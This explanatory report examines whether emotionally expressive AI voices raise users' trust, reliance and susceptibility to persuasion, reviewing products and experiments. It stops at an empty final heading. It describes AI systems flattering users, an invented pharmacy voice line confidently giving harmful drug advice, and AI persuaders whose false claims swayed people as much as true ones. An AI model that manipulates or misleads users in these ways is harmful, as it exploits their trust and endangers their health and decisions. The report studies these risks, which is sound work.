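# Emotionally expressive voice interfaces and their effect on user trust and persuasion

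## How machines speak expressively and listen for emotion

An expressive voice interface is a computer system that people talk to and that answers in a synthetic voice conveying feeling. The voice does this partly through prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, rhythm, pace and voice quality of speech, and partly through nonverbal vocalisations such as a laugh, a sigh, a gasp or an "um". For years the voices in phones and speakers read text in much the same even tone, whatever its subject. As of late 2026, several companies offer voices that can laugh, hesitate or murmur "mhmm" while the user is still talking, and some say their systems also respond to the user's tone.

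More than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), though that figure includes people who only dictate text. People also easily anthropomorphize, meaning they attribute human traits such as feeling or intention to things that are not human. Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann (2025), in *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?*, reviewed 24 studies, ten of them on machine voices, and found that the sound of a voice affects how trustworthy listeners judge it to be, for machines as well as for people. It is much less settled whether a warm or hesitant machine voice also changes what people believe, reveal and do.

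### One sentence through two systems

Suppose a clinic's phone booking system offers a caller an appointment on Thursday. The caller pauses for two seconds, then says quietly, in a slightly shaky voice, "No, Thursday's fine."

Older systems chain three programs. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text, such as "No, Thursday's fine." A language model, the kind of program behind text chatbots, composes a reply, perhaps "Great, you're booked for Thursday." A text-to-speech program reads the reply aloud. Any pause or shake in the speaker's voice is lost at the first stage, and the later stages can't recover it. The original ChatGPT Voice worked like this. Uberti and Malkani (2026), two OpenAI engineers, fault the design in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* for its delays and for ignoring tone and pacing.

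A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio directly, so the shake in the caller's voice reaches the model along with the words. The shake can affect both what the model says and how it says it. The model might reply, more slowly than usual, "Are you sure? I could look for something sooner." It might instead book Thursday in a delighted voice. The design keeps the information available, but training determines what the model does with it.

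ChatGPT's second voice system, Advanced Voice Mode, had this design but still worked in turns. A small separate program, the turn detector, inferred from silence that the user had finished, so the model could talk over someone who had paused to think. GPT-Live, which replaced it as the default in July 2026, has no turn detector in the audio path. It is full-duplex, a telephone term for a line that carries sound both ways at once. The model processes incoming audio while it generates its own, and it chooses many times a second whether to speak, wait or interrupt. This is how it can say "mhmm" in the middle of a user's sentence. OpenAI reports that people strongly preferred GPT-Live to the older mode in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. But the new system also gave smarter answers and had remastered voices, so the preference can't be attributed to timing or expression alone.

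GPT-Live still relies partly on text. It passes harder questions to a second model while it keeps the conversation going, and OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes that second model as a text model, such as GPT-6 Astra. A shake in the caller's voice would presumably reach the second model only if the voice model described it in words.

### How a synthetic voice gets its expression

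A voice model learns expression from its training recordings. If it learns from actors reading neutral sentences in a studio, it will tend to sound like them, while a model trained on conversations can also reproduce their breaths and false starts. Makers rarely describe the recordings in detail. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model, lists public internet data, material from partners, and material from users and human trainers. An outsider can't tell from this list how much laughter the model learned from or whose laughter it was.

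Many current systems treat sound roughly as a language model treats text. A program called a codec cuts the recording into short slices and replaces each slice with one or more codes, called audio tokens, from a fixed inventory. The model learns to predict the next token from the ones before it, and a decoder turns the predicted tokens back into a sound wave. The codec also encodes laughter as tokens, so the model can learn to slide from a word into a chuckle and back from recordings of people doing so, without anyone programming a laughing routine.

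Developers control the delivery mostly in plain language. With GPT-Live, they set tone, pace and conversational style in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS* introduced audio tags, which are plain-language commands placed inside the text to be spoken. The clinic could put a tag for a soft, unhurried delivery before "I could look for something sooner". The newer models on Google DeepMind's *Speech generation* page also let developers separate the dialogue from acting notes on emotion, tone and volume.

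A text-to-speech model can also choose a delivery from context. *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) gives the example of "I need you to stay calm", which a doctor would say gently to a frightened patient and a character in a war game would shout at his squad. These voices are difficult to study because the same words can carry different messages depending on the delivery.

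Some instructions about tone depend on the user. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) announced GPT-Realtime-2, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new voice model brings GPT-5-level reasoning to real-time conversations* relayed the company's description of the model as calm while solving a problem, empathetic with frustrated users, and upbeat after a success. To adjust its tone this way, a system has to detect the user's frustration. The user's words may be enough ("this is the third time I've called"), but when they aren't, the system has to rely on the sound of the user's voice.

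### Explicit and implicit detection of tone

The explicit way to detect emotion is speech emotion recognition, software that assigns emotion labels or scores to a speaker from the sound of the voice. It begins with measurable quantities. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues list the usual ones: fundamental frequency, which listeners perceive as pitch and which averages 100 to 120 hertz in men and 200 to 240 in women; amplitude, which they perceive as loudness; and speech rate, about four to six syllables a second in English. Jitter and shimmer are tiny irregularities in pitch and loudness, which a shaking voice might show. A classifier, trained on recordings that human raters have labelled, converts such measurements (or features learned in training) into an output like "sad 0.6, neutral 0.3, angry 0.1". A developer can add this to the old three-part chain by passing the label, which may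 be wrong, to the language model along with the transcript.

A speech-to-speech model needs no such component. It may respond differently to a shaky "fine" than to a cheerful one because people did so in its training data, without having to label the speaker "sad".

This makes the implicit route much harder to inspect. With a classifier, an auditor can read the label for the clinic call, compare it with human listeners' judgments, and switch the component off to see what changes. In a speech-to-speech model, the same influence, if it exists, is spread across a very large number of unlabeled internal values. An auditor can play the model identical words in several tones, repeating each because replies vary by chance, and look for differences in how it answers. This shows whether tone matters for those test sentences, but not whether the model represents anything like sadness or reacts to something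 cruder, such as low volume. Researchers with access to the model's internals can train a small classifier on them, but success would prove only that the information is present, and the model may not be using it.

It is hard to judge tone from ordinary records of a conversation. Uberti and Malkani explain that parts of OpenAI's analytics and safety systems still work on separate messages, which a server reconstructs from partial transcripts and timing signals. In one set of safety tests, OpenAI transcribed recordings from consenting users, then generated and scored the model's responses. Other tests used synthetic speech as the input, and OpenAI also checks both sides of live conversations as they happen. But a reviewer who has only the transcript of the clinic call will see "Are you sure?" and won't know whether the voice sounded kind or impatient.

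### Voice products in late 2026

In its launch pages for GPT-Live, OpenAI describes better listening in terms of pauses, interruptions and background noise, and doesn't claim that the model identifies how a user feels. The company claimed more for its 2025 model, gpt-realtime. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s real-time API picks up laughter, accents, and switches languages*, OpenAI said that model could pick up nonverbal cues like laughter and adjust its own tone. GPT-Live probably kept that ability, so the launch pages are weak evidence about what it does with tone.

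Google has made bolder claims. Google's *Advanced audio dialog and generation with Gemini 2.5* presented a feature named "affective dialog", in which the model responds to the user's tone of voice. The developer documentation, Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API*, says the model understands users' emotional expressions and responds to them appropriately, which is a much stronger claim. For a later version, The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet* reported Google's claim of better detection of "pitch and emotions", which groups a measurable property of the voice with a state that has to be inferred.

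Google's newest conversational model, Gemini 4 Live, dates from December 2, 2026. *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) describes faster audio and more than 2,000 voices, and *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live* (McNeal, 2026) reports that voice responses are more than three times faster. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* page claims that the company's live models in general understand the rhythm of speech and when to stay silent.

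Other products focus on expressive speech. *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello* (Rechis and Cowen, 2026) presented Google's new text-to-speech models in September 2026 as the company's most expressive yet. Five days later, the voice company ElevenLabs introduced Eleven v4. Staniszewski and Dabkowski say it interprets tone and emotion, but a text-to-speech model works from a script, so it interprets the script's tone, not the user's. Both companies claim first place, ElevenLabs in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and Google in an index from the voice company Hume AI. ElevenLabs also says about 75% of listeners preferred its model in blind comparisons, though preferring a voice does not necessarily mean trusting it.

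*Voxtral 3*, the French company Mistral's kit for building voice agents, combines transcription and speech synthesis with "emotional adaptability". It looks like the older chained design with a better voice. Microsoft made voice agents generally available on its Foundry platform in November 2026 and advertises human-like voices. These are the companies' own descriptions of their products.

### Trust, reliance, disclosure and persuasion

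Trust is a user's belief that a system is competent, honest or well-meaning. Researchers usually measure it by having people listen to a voice and rate it in a questionnaire, often on a seven-point or nine-point scale. In their review, Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues note that researchers tend to study trust as a relation with three parts, "A trusts B to do X". A general rating leaves out the X, although someone may well trust a voice to give directions but not to keep a secret. Ratings of short clips also capture first impressions rather than trust after weeks of use. In work cited in the review, listeners' impressions of trustworthiness built up over the first 800 milliseconds of hearing a voice.

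Reliance means acting on what a system says, so only behaviour can show it. One classic measure is the investment game. A player receives, say, 10 dollars and may send any part of it to a partner. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the partner chooses how much to return. A player who sends 6 dollars ends up with 13 if the partner returns half of the 18, and with 4 if the partner keeps everything. When the player has heard the partner's voice first, the amount sent shows how much the player will risk on that voice. This result belongs with reliance because it is something people do, although psychologists often classify it as trust. Another measure is how far users shift their answers towards a system's advice. If a user guesses 40, hears the system suggest 60 and settles on 55, the user has moved 15 of the 20 points towards the advice, a weight of 0.75.

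More reliance isn't always better. Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with how reliable the system really is, and to test for it an experimenter has to make the system wrong some of the time. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions people follow a flat voice on 80% of the occasions when it is right and 40% of those when it is wrong, and that a warm voice raises these figures to 90% and 50%. Reliance has gone up by ten points. If the system is wrong half the time, though, people finish with 70% correct answers in both cases. The warm voice made them more compliant and no better at telling good advice from bad. (OpenAI's safety tests use the phrase "emotional reliance" for something else, closer to dependence or attachment.)

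Self-disclosure is telling the system personal facts, thoughts or feelings. Researchers can ask people how much they revealed, or have trained raters score the transcripts, ideally without knowing which voice each person heard. "I live in Leeds" would score low and "I've been lonely since the divorce" would score high. Counting words takes less work, but a long answer may reveal very little.

A persuasion effect is the change in an attitude or action that a message causes, measured against a control group. If support for a policy rises from 50 to 58 on a 100-point scale among people who heard the message, and from 50 to 52 among people who heard something unrelated, the effect is six points. Text might have had the same effect, so testing whether the voice mattered requires another group that gets the same arguments in a different form.

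Giving two groups of users "the same arguments" in different voices is difficult. If an experimenter tells a speech-to-speech model to be warm, it will probably change its sentences as well as its tone, adding sympathy or asking more questions. Users then answer differently, and after a few exchanges the two groups have had different conversations, so any gap in trust between them could come from the wording. To isolate the effect of the voice, the experimenter has to keep the words constant and change only the delivery. The old three-part chain makes this easier because it can send one text to two voices.

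In *Processing of prosodic cues of uncertainty in autistic and non-autistic adults*, Bellinghausen, Schröder and colleagues (2024) varied pause, intonation and hesitation in a machine's synthetic speech and had 28 autistic and 28 non-autistic adults rate how uncertain each answer sounded. Both groups reliably perceived the different levels of uncertainty. The study did not test whether people would trust the hesitant answers less or be less likely to act on them.

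A fixed script gives researchers this control, but it can't respond to the listener as the new products are meant to. Live experiments allow responses, but the wording is no longer fixed. In some, known as Wizard of Oz experiments, a hidden researcher operates the supposed machine. The choice of voice also matters. In the studies of machine voices that Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues reviewed, the median number of voices was two and the most common was one. When each condition uses a single voice, an apparent effect of warmth may be an effect of that particular voice.

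## The case that a humanlike voice wins trust it has not earned

The main worry about expressive voices is that people respond to a humanlike voice much as they respond to a person, and give it some of the trust they would give a person whether or not the system deserves it. This worry is older than the products, and most versions of the argument go back to Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, two communication researchers at Stanford University whose research programme in the 1990s became known as "computers are social actors".

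### Computers as social actors

Reeves and Nass set out the theory in *The Media Equation* (1996). For nearly all of human history, anything that talked, took turns or gave praise was a person, so people evolved quick, automatic reactions to those cues. Computers are too recent for people to have evolved separate reactions to them, so people react the same way to a machine that gives the same cues. Reeves and Nass reserved the word "anthropomorphism" for the conscious belief that a machine has human traits, which they thought social responses didn't require. They wrote that "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic" (quoted in Heyselaar, 2023, *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*). They also claimed to have found these responses in every group they tested, regardless of age or knowledge of technology.

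One of their best-known experiments, from 1994, tested politeness using only text. A computer presented students with 20 facts about American culture, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. Ten students rated the computer on the same machine, and ten on an identical machine in another room. People tend to soften criticism when the person they are criticising asks for it, and the students seemed to do the same for the computer. The average score was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other.

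B. J. Fogg and Nass tested flattery, also in text, in *Silicon Sycophants* (1997). They told some participants that the computer's praise had nothing to do with the quality of their work. These participants still thought better of the computer, and of their own performance, than people who got neutral feedback did. This is probably the programme's best evidence that people can respond socially to a computer even when they know the response is unwarranted.

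Voice made the effects easier to produce. In another 1994 experiment, which used recorded speech, students treated two voices from one computer as two speakers, and one voice from two computers as a single speaker. For *Does Computer-Synthesized Speech Manifest Personality?* (2001), Nass and Kwan Min Lee sorted participants into introverts and extroverts and sent them to a mock bookselling website, where an obviously artificial voice read out book reviews. Everyone heard the same words, but one version of the voice was louder, faster and higher, with more varied pitch. Participants heard that version as extroverted and the other as introverted. They preferred the voice that matched their own personality, and they thought better of the review and the reviewer when they heard it.

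Nass and Lee concluded that designers who want users to like and trust a system should choose its speech rate and pitch to suit the user and the content. Nass and Scott Brave gave similar advice in their book *Wired for Speech* (2005). A critic would object that a bookseller could follow this advice and gain trust without recommending better books.

### Hearing a mind in a voice

In *The Sound of Intellect* (2015), psychologists Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley studied what a voice adds to words. Business students gave short pitches to employers, and other people read the transcript, listened to the recording or watched the video. Listeners judged the candidates more intelligent and thoughtful than readers did, and were more interested in hiring them. Adding video to the audio made little difference.

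In their *Mistaking Minds and Machines* (2016), participants guessed whether a person or a computer had created a text. Some read the text, while others heard an actor speak it. The listeners were more likely to guess a person, even when a computer had generated the script. Subtitled video of a person performing the script, without the sound, had no such effect. In the last experiment, the actors' delivery varied. When it lacked natural changes of pace and intonation, listeners were no more likely than readers to guess a person.

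That last result matters most for expressive voices, because the newer products add changes of pace and intonation. When psychologists ask what separates humans from nonhumans, most people mention thinking and feeling, according to an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Varied prosody seems to give listeners evidence of both. But the voices in these experiments were human, and participants were guessing whether an unknown author was a human or a machine. People who open ChatGPT already know it is a machine. Schroeder and Epley showed that prosody can suggest a mind when the source is in doubt, but they did not show that it raises trust in a known machine.

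Later, with Michael Kardas, they found that people also credited political opponents with more of a mind when they heard the opponents' opinions than when they read them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Hearing an Opinion Spoken Aloud Humanizes the Person Behind It* quotes Schroeder as saying that preliminary evidence from one of these studies of human speakers suggests the medium may even affect how persuasive an opinion is.

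### From social cues to unearned trust

Suppose a woman asks a pharmacy's voice line whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. The system pauses as if to check, then answers in a warm voice, "Hmm, good question. Yes, you'll be fine." This is bad advice, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some drugs that lower it.

The pause and the warmth make the voice sound like somebody who is thinking and who cares, which suggests a mind in the way that Schroeder and Epley describe. People apply social rules to a speaker who seems to have a mind. It's a little rude to ask a helpful person "are you sure?", and people who have received help feel that they owe something in return. In another text experiment, Fogg and Nass found that people did more work for a computer that had helped them earlier than for a different computer. If the caller is like the participants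 in the flattery experiment, knowing that she is talking to a machine won't stop these reactions.

These vocal cues don't depend on whether the answer is right, and the same sentence would be just as wrong in a flat voice. So if the warm voice makes the caller more willing to take the ibuprofen, it has raised her trust without making the system more reliable. A human pharmacist's cues would carry some information, because people often hesitate when they're unsure. But a synthetic voice may hesitate only because the speakers in its training recordings did, or because someone wrote "hmm" into the script.

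Anuschka Schmitt, who studies information systems at the London School of Economics, argues that a natural voice makes a system seem more capable than it is. In LSE's *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (2025), she explains the effect by stimulus generalisation, the habit of applying past experience to anything that resembles it. People can therefore react to a humanlike voice as they would to a person, even when they know a machine is talking. She argues that a very humanlike voice may foster too much trust in areas like surgery or financial advice, where users' trust needs to match what the system can do. In her account, pitch, rhythm, pacing and pauses produce the effect in combination. Her conclusions rest on a review of earlier research and real-world cases, not a new experiment.

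The flattery result gives some support to the step about the user's knowledge, but the step from social rules to trust has much less. If the students in 1994 were being polite, they said something kinder than they thought. The lower score they gave on the other machine was then nearer to their real opinion, and the higher score didn't reflect any extra trust. The same could happen in a modern study that has people rate a warm voice in a questionnaire, particularly if the voice itself asks the questions. Only a test of whether people rely on the voice more would settle whether they trust it more.

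More recent trust experiments have had mixed results. *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which people kept trusting an agent with a "smiling" voice despite evidence that it didn't deserve their trust. In the paper's own experiment, which used videos of a talking speaker or robot, a more human voice changed how human the agent seemed but had no significant effect on trust.

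### OpenAI's warning about emotional reliance

OpenAI made much the same argument about its own product in 2024. The *GPT-4o System Card*, which covers the speech-to-speech model behind Advanced Voice Mode, has a section on anthropomorphism and emotional reliance. In it, OpenAI notes that language models sometimes state falsehoods, which can lead to misplaced trust, and warns that a humanlike voice may make this worse, "leading to increasingly miscalibrated trust".

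OpenAI's evidence was thin and concerned attachment more than trust. During early testing, some users spoke to the model in ways that might indicate a bond, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these cases appeared benign, but that it needed to study what happens over longer periods. It also thought users might come to need less human contact, which could help lonely people but might harm healthy relationships. Because the model lets users interrupt at any time, long use might also affect their manners with other people.

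OpenAI promised further research, and a four-week trial comparing text and voice in ChatGPT followed in 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* announced that the company would add emotional reliance to its standard baseline safety tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the August version of ChatGPT's default model scored 0.507 on emotional reliance and the October version scored 0.976, where 1 would mean that every reply passed.

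That is a large improvement, but only in the model's replies. Another language model graded them, and OpenAI says it checked for content that breaks the company's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment. A reply like the pharmacy line's "Yes, you'll be fine" encourages no attachment, so it can pass this check and still leave the user too trusting.

OpenAI added audio-focused tests for GPT-Live, and IT Brief UK lists emotional reliance among the subjects they cover. According to eWeek's *GPT-Live Explained*, the company insists that the product is an assistant and not a companion. But it has kept making the voice more humanlike, and it advertises GPT-Live as feeling much more like a real conversation. OpenAI seems to have decided to manage the risk through what the model says, while the cues that prompted the 2024 warning have grown stronger. It is still unclear how serious the attachment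 risk is. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but no proof of true psychological attachment.

### Whether the social response wears off

The main objection is that the founding result may no longer hold. In 2022 Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the original scripts. As in 1994, the computer used no voice, showed no pictures of people and never called itself "I". It taught the same kind of facts, gave everyone the same test results and praised itself. Then 74 participants rated the computer on the machine they had just used, and 58 rated it on an identical one next door.

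Both groups gave it an average of 5.7. The original difference had been very large, about one and a half standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread). The new study was large enough to make a politeness effect much bigger than a third of a standard deviation unlikely. People telling white lies also tend to give more uniform answers. Heyselaar checked for this second sign of politeness and didn't find it, though the 1994 study had.

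Heyselaar's explanation is novelty. In the early 1990s, few people had ever met a computer that behaved socially, whereas students in 2022 had grown up with them. Some evidence from other studies supports this. Children at first learned more from robot tutors than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. In one study, people who chatted with a text chatbot over three weeks rated its intimacy and likability lower with each conversation.

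But the experiment didn't test novelty, because Heyselaar neither varied nor measured how familiar participants were with social machines. Heyselaar also suggests that people may now assume all computers share data, in which case participants may have been polite on both machines. The scores would fit this explanation, since 5.7 is close to the "polite" 5.6 of 1994, though comparing raw scores across three decades is risky. The original result may also have been inflated. With ten people in each group, a difference had to be close to a full standard deviation to be statistically significant, so a modest effect could have reached significance only if it was greatly overestimated.

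Heyselaar also sorts studies in the wider literature by novelty after seeing their results, which makes the novelty explanation look stronger than it is. A text chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021 are counted as no longer novel because people didn't respond to them socially, yet a lost robot in 2016 is counted as novel. Few people had much experience of robots in either 2016 or 2021.

If novelty explains any extra trust in speech-to-speech models, that trust should peak in the first weeks and then fade, soonest among heavy users. It might return for a while whenever a new release sounds more human. Much of the fading might happen quickly, since so many people already talk to ChatGPT every week. Reeves and Nass would expect no fading, because they thought experience made no difference.

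A third explanation is that the response depends on the strength of the social cues. Heyselaar, like the original researchers, deliberately removed nearly all of them. A voice that laughs and murmurs "mhmm" supplies many more, and people hear those sounds from each other every day, so the sounds may never come to seem like old technology. On this view, people could stop responding socially to a plain desktop computer but still respond that way to a humanlike voice. The replication refutes the claim that any social cue from any machine will always work on everyone, but it can't show whether a voice's influence fades, because nobody in the experiment heard one.

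## The case for expressive voices

People who think the worry about expressive voices is exaggerated make two arguments. The first is that persuasion depends mostly on the words, so a warmer delivery can't add much. The second is that expressive voices help users by making systems easier to use, and could even let people hear when an answer is doubtful.

### Persuasion by quantity of information

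The best evidence for the first argument comes from text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered the experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data, and didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

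In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Compared with that group, ordinary online workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, the top performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and stood to win up to £1,000.

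Professional canvassers did no better. In the third experiment, 19 of them moved opinion by 6.9 points, and the AI was 5.9 points ahead. The fourth used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. (The June version of the paper put the ratio at nearly three.)

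The second experiment tested possible reasons for the AI's lead. Debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. To narrow this gap, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. When the researchers instead limited an AI to human speed and message length, the difference between it and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

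The proposed explanation is the number of checkable claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 in a conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Accuracy seemed to matter little, since false claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. The slowed AI seemed more human to people than the unrestricted one but persuaded them less. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or attentive listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

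This probably isn't the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies they made only four or five per conversation. They tied with an AI that made 12, so each of their claims must have been more persuasive on average. The restriction also changed length and speed together, and a slower exchange gives people more time to think of objections.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, draws a similar lesson from an earlier text experiment with more than 42,000 people. Models that included more facts were more persuasive, while tailoring the arguments to the person had little effect. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks the harder problem for any persuader is getting someone's attention.

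### From typing to talking

Speech carries fewer facts per minute than the AI's text did. Six or seven replies of 294 words come to about 1,900 words, which would take roughly ten minutes to say aloud without a break, and few callers would listen for that long. In *Voicing Uncertainty*, Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) gave people the same weather forecast as text or as synthetic speech. Decisions took 36 seconds on average with the text and 51 with the speech. So if persuasion depends on the quantity of information, a talking AI should be less persuasive than a typing one, however warm it sounds.

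A talking AI might do better than tie with a human expert, because the slowed AI produced only about 36 words a minute, several times slower than ordinary speech. But a phone call would also slow the AI from its usual text speed and let the human go faster, since people talk much faster than they type. Hackenburg and colleagues leave spoken conversation to future research, and only experiments that vary the voice itself can show how much delivery adds.

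Information may also matter less outside a debate. A company that wants a lonely user to renew a companion app subscription has few facts to offer, and mostly sells the feeling of being understood. The participants in these experiments were paid to talk to a stranger, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that experienced salespeople, or people whom the listener already knows and trusts, may do better than the persuaders they tested. In the donation experiment, which is the closest of the four to a sale, the researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. But participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, so it's hard to say how much of its success came from the facts.

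The AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey, mostly about ten months later. Lasting influence may therefore depend on how often people come back, and an agreeable voice could do much to bring them back even if it added nothing to any single argument. Simon's point about attention also applies here, because a voice that people enjoy may hold their attention for longer. Trials that follow users for weeks, including those that measure loneliness, are better evidence on this than debates are.

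In *More than scientists*, a study of human speakers, viewers watched videos about climate change. The speaker's attributes, such as age and attractiveness, explained over 21% of the variation in viewers' motivation to act, while simple measures of wording, such as message length and sentence length, explained 3%. The wording measures capture very little of an argument's quality, though, and viewers could see the speakers as well as hear them.

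### The designers' case

The companies that build expressive voices make the second argument most strongly, and they have a commercial interest in it. Iribe and Kumar (2025) wrote *Crossing the uncanny valley of conversational voice* for Sesame, a company developing AI companions. They argue that an assistant with a neutral tone loses its place in people's lives once the novelty wears off, and that its flatness becomes "exhausting". Their goal is dialogue that "builds confidence and trust over time". Hume AI, which sells data and evaluations to makers of voice systems, says that most AI still misses the vocal expressions that "shape trust in real interactions". OpenAI promises developers voice experiences that feel more natural.

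These statements are hard to reconcile with the first argument. If vocal expression shapes trust as much as Hume AI believes, delivery has considerable influence after all. The two views are compatible only if trusting a system is fairly separate from changing one's mind about a policy, which it may be.

Sesame's published evidence is about how natural its voice sounds. Eighty paid listeners compared generated speech with recordings of people. They had no clear preference when they heard the clips alone, but consistently favoured the human recording when they also heard the preceding 90 seconds of conversation. This is a fair test of whether the delivery suits the moment, but it didn't measure whether users understood more or made better decisions.

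### Access, comprehension and comfort

The most obvious benefit of a voice is that people can use a system when they are driving or can't see a screen, read well or type. In *Evaluating Clinician Expectations of mHealth Solutions to Increase Rapid-Screening*, a small interview study about testing migrants in France for HIV and hepatitis, two participants suggested audio, and one pointed out that it would help patients who cannot read. OpenAI's live translation model, announced in May 2026, accepts speech in more than 70 languages and translates it into 13.

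Most of this benefit comes from speech itself. A flat voice can also read a letter aloud to a blind person, so the case for expression needs evidence that an expressive voice helps more. Even the general claim about access can fail when tested. *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention* describes a Dutch obesity-prevention trial in which researchers expected video to help less educated people in particular. The video version worked better than the text overall, but people with less education gained no more from it than others did.

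The evidence on comprehension is mixed. Stokes and colleagues cite research in which people remembered more of a short paragraph when they heard it and more of a long passage when they read it. That favours speech for a bus time and text for the terms of a mortgage. The evidence on comfort is stronger. Listeners in *The Human Takes It All* rated more humanlike synthetic voices as less eerie and more likable, which matters to people who listen to a machine for hours a day.

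A voice can help in all these ways and still leave people trusting it too much. Patients who can't read the leaflet gain the most from a spoken answer, but they are also the least able to check it.

### Letting users hear doubt

Prosody could directly help users calibrate their trust if a system sounded unsure when it was likely to be wrong. Wording alone doesn't always convey uncertainty. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from text chatbots, participants rated the answers as confident even when the wording was tentative, as in "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration."

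Vocal cues can convey uncertainty clearly. In an experiment by Bellinghausen and colleagues on hesitant synthetic speech, a plain one-word answer received an average rating of 4.18 on a scale from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain). A four-second pause lowered the average to 3.21, and an "uh" lowered it to 2.48. A pause, an "uh" and a sharply rising pitch together lowered it to 1.59.

The key experiment on whether such cues help people decide is by Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*. They had 98 students identify ships through a simulated periscope with spoken advice from a system called SAM, which was right half the time. SAM's voice was a recording of a man, processed to sound robotic. One group heard it in a monotone, and a second heard it rise and fall at random. A third heard it fall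 when SAM was right and rise on whichever part of the answer was wrong.

Carter and colleagues measured calibration with a statistic called d′, which compares how often people accept good advice with how often they accept bad advice. It is zero when they can't tell the two apart. A d′ of 2 corresponds to accepting 84% of correct answers and 16% of wrong ones. The monotone group averaged 2.06 and the random group 2.16. The group with informative inflections averaged 4.54, which would correspond to accepting about 99% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones. Students in this group were also more confident in the advice they accepted. The random inflections made SAM sound more human than the monotone did, but they didn't help students judge its advice.

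This is strong evidence that people can use a doubtful tone when conditions are nearly ideal. SAM's inflection was never wrong, because the experimenters knew every answer in advance. They had also told the students in this group what the inflections meant and had them practise telling one from another. A warning beep might have worked just as well, and Carter and colleagues' theory predicts that any signal of likely error would help.

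A real system would first have to detect when it was likely to be wrong. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that language models are often overconfident and argues that they should signal doubt somewhat as people do. *MetaFaith* (2025) includes a prompt that allows a text model to write "uh" only when the word matches its actual confidence. Without a link like this between expression and confidence, an expressive voice would resemble SAM's random version. Saying "Hmm, good question" would make the pharmacy line sound more human, but it wouldn't help the caller spot the bad advice.

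Results are less encouraging when listeners get no training. Stokes and colleagues slowed their synthetic voices and lowered the pitch slightly on hedging words such as "could potentially". The 218 participants decided whether to pay for salting the roads before a possible frost. People who heard the forecast were more confident in their decisions than those who read it (85.5 against 82.4, on a scale from 50 to 100), but they made fewer rational decisions and more risky ones. Their trust ratings were not significantly higher. The vocal cues did not make listeners more cautious than readers, but since every spoken forecast included them, the experiment can't show whether they helped or hurt.

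A doubtful tone would be most useful before users have seen how often the system fails. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an experiment with an assistant that sent users messages, users' trust was high from the first question and fell only as they saw mistakes.

Expressing doubt can also put people off good advice. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept an AI's answers, without making their decisions more accurate. A company that added doubt to its voice might therefore see customers follow its advice less often, without making better decisions unless the doubt tracked real errors. Iribe and Kumar's list of four components for the voice Sesame wants to build has emotional intelligence, conversational timing, awareness of context and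 a consistent personality, but not signalling uncertainty.

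## Whether a more humanlike voice raises trust

Listeners often rate more humanlike voices as more trustworthy, but researchers have seldom tested whether listeners act on that opinion, and the few tests have given mixed results. People who worry about expressive voices and people who build them mostly agree that a more humanlike voice wins more trust, but both groups are more confident than this evidence justifies.

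### Pitch and pace

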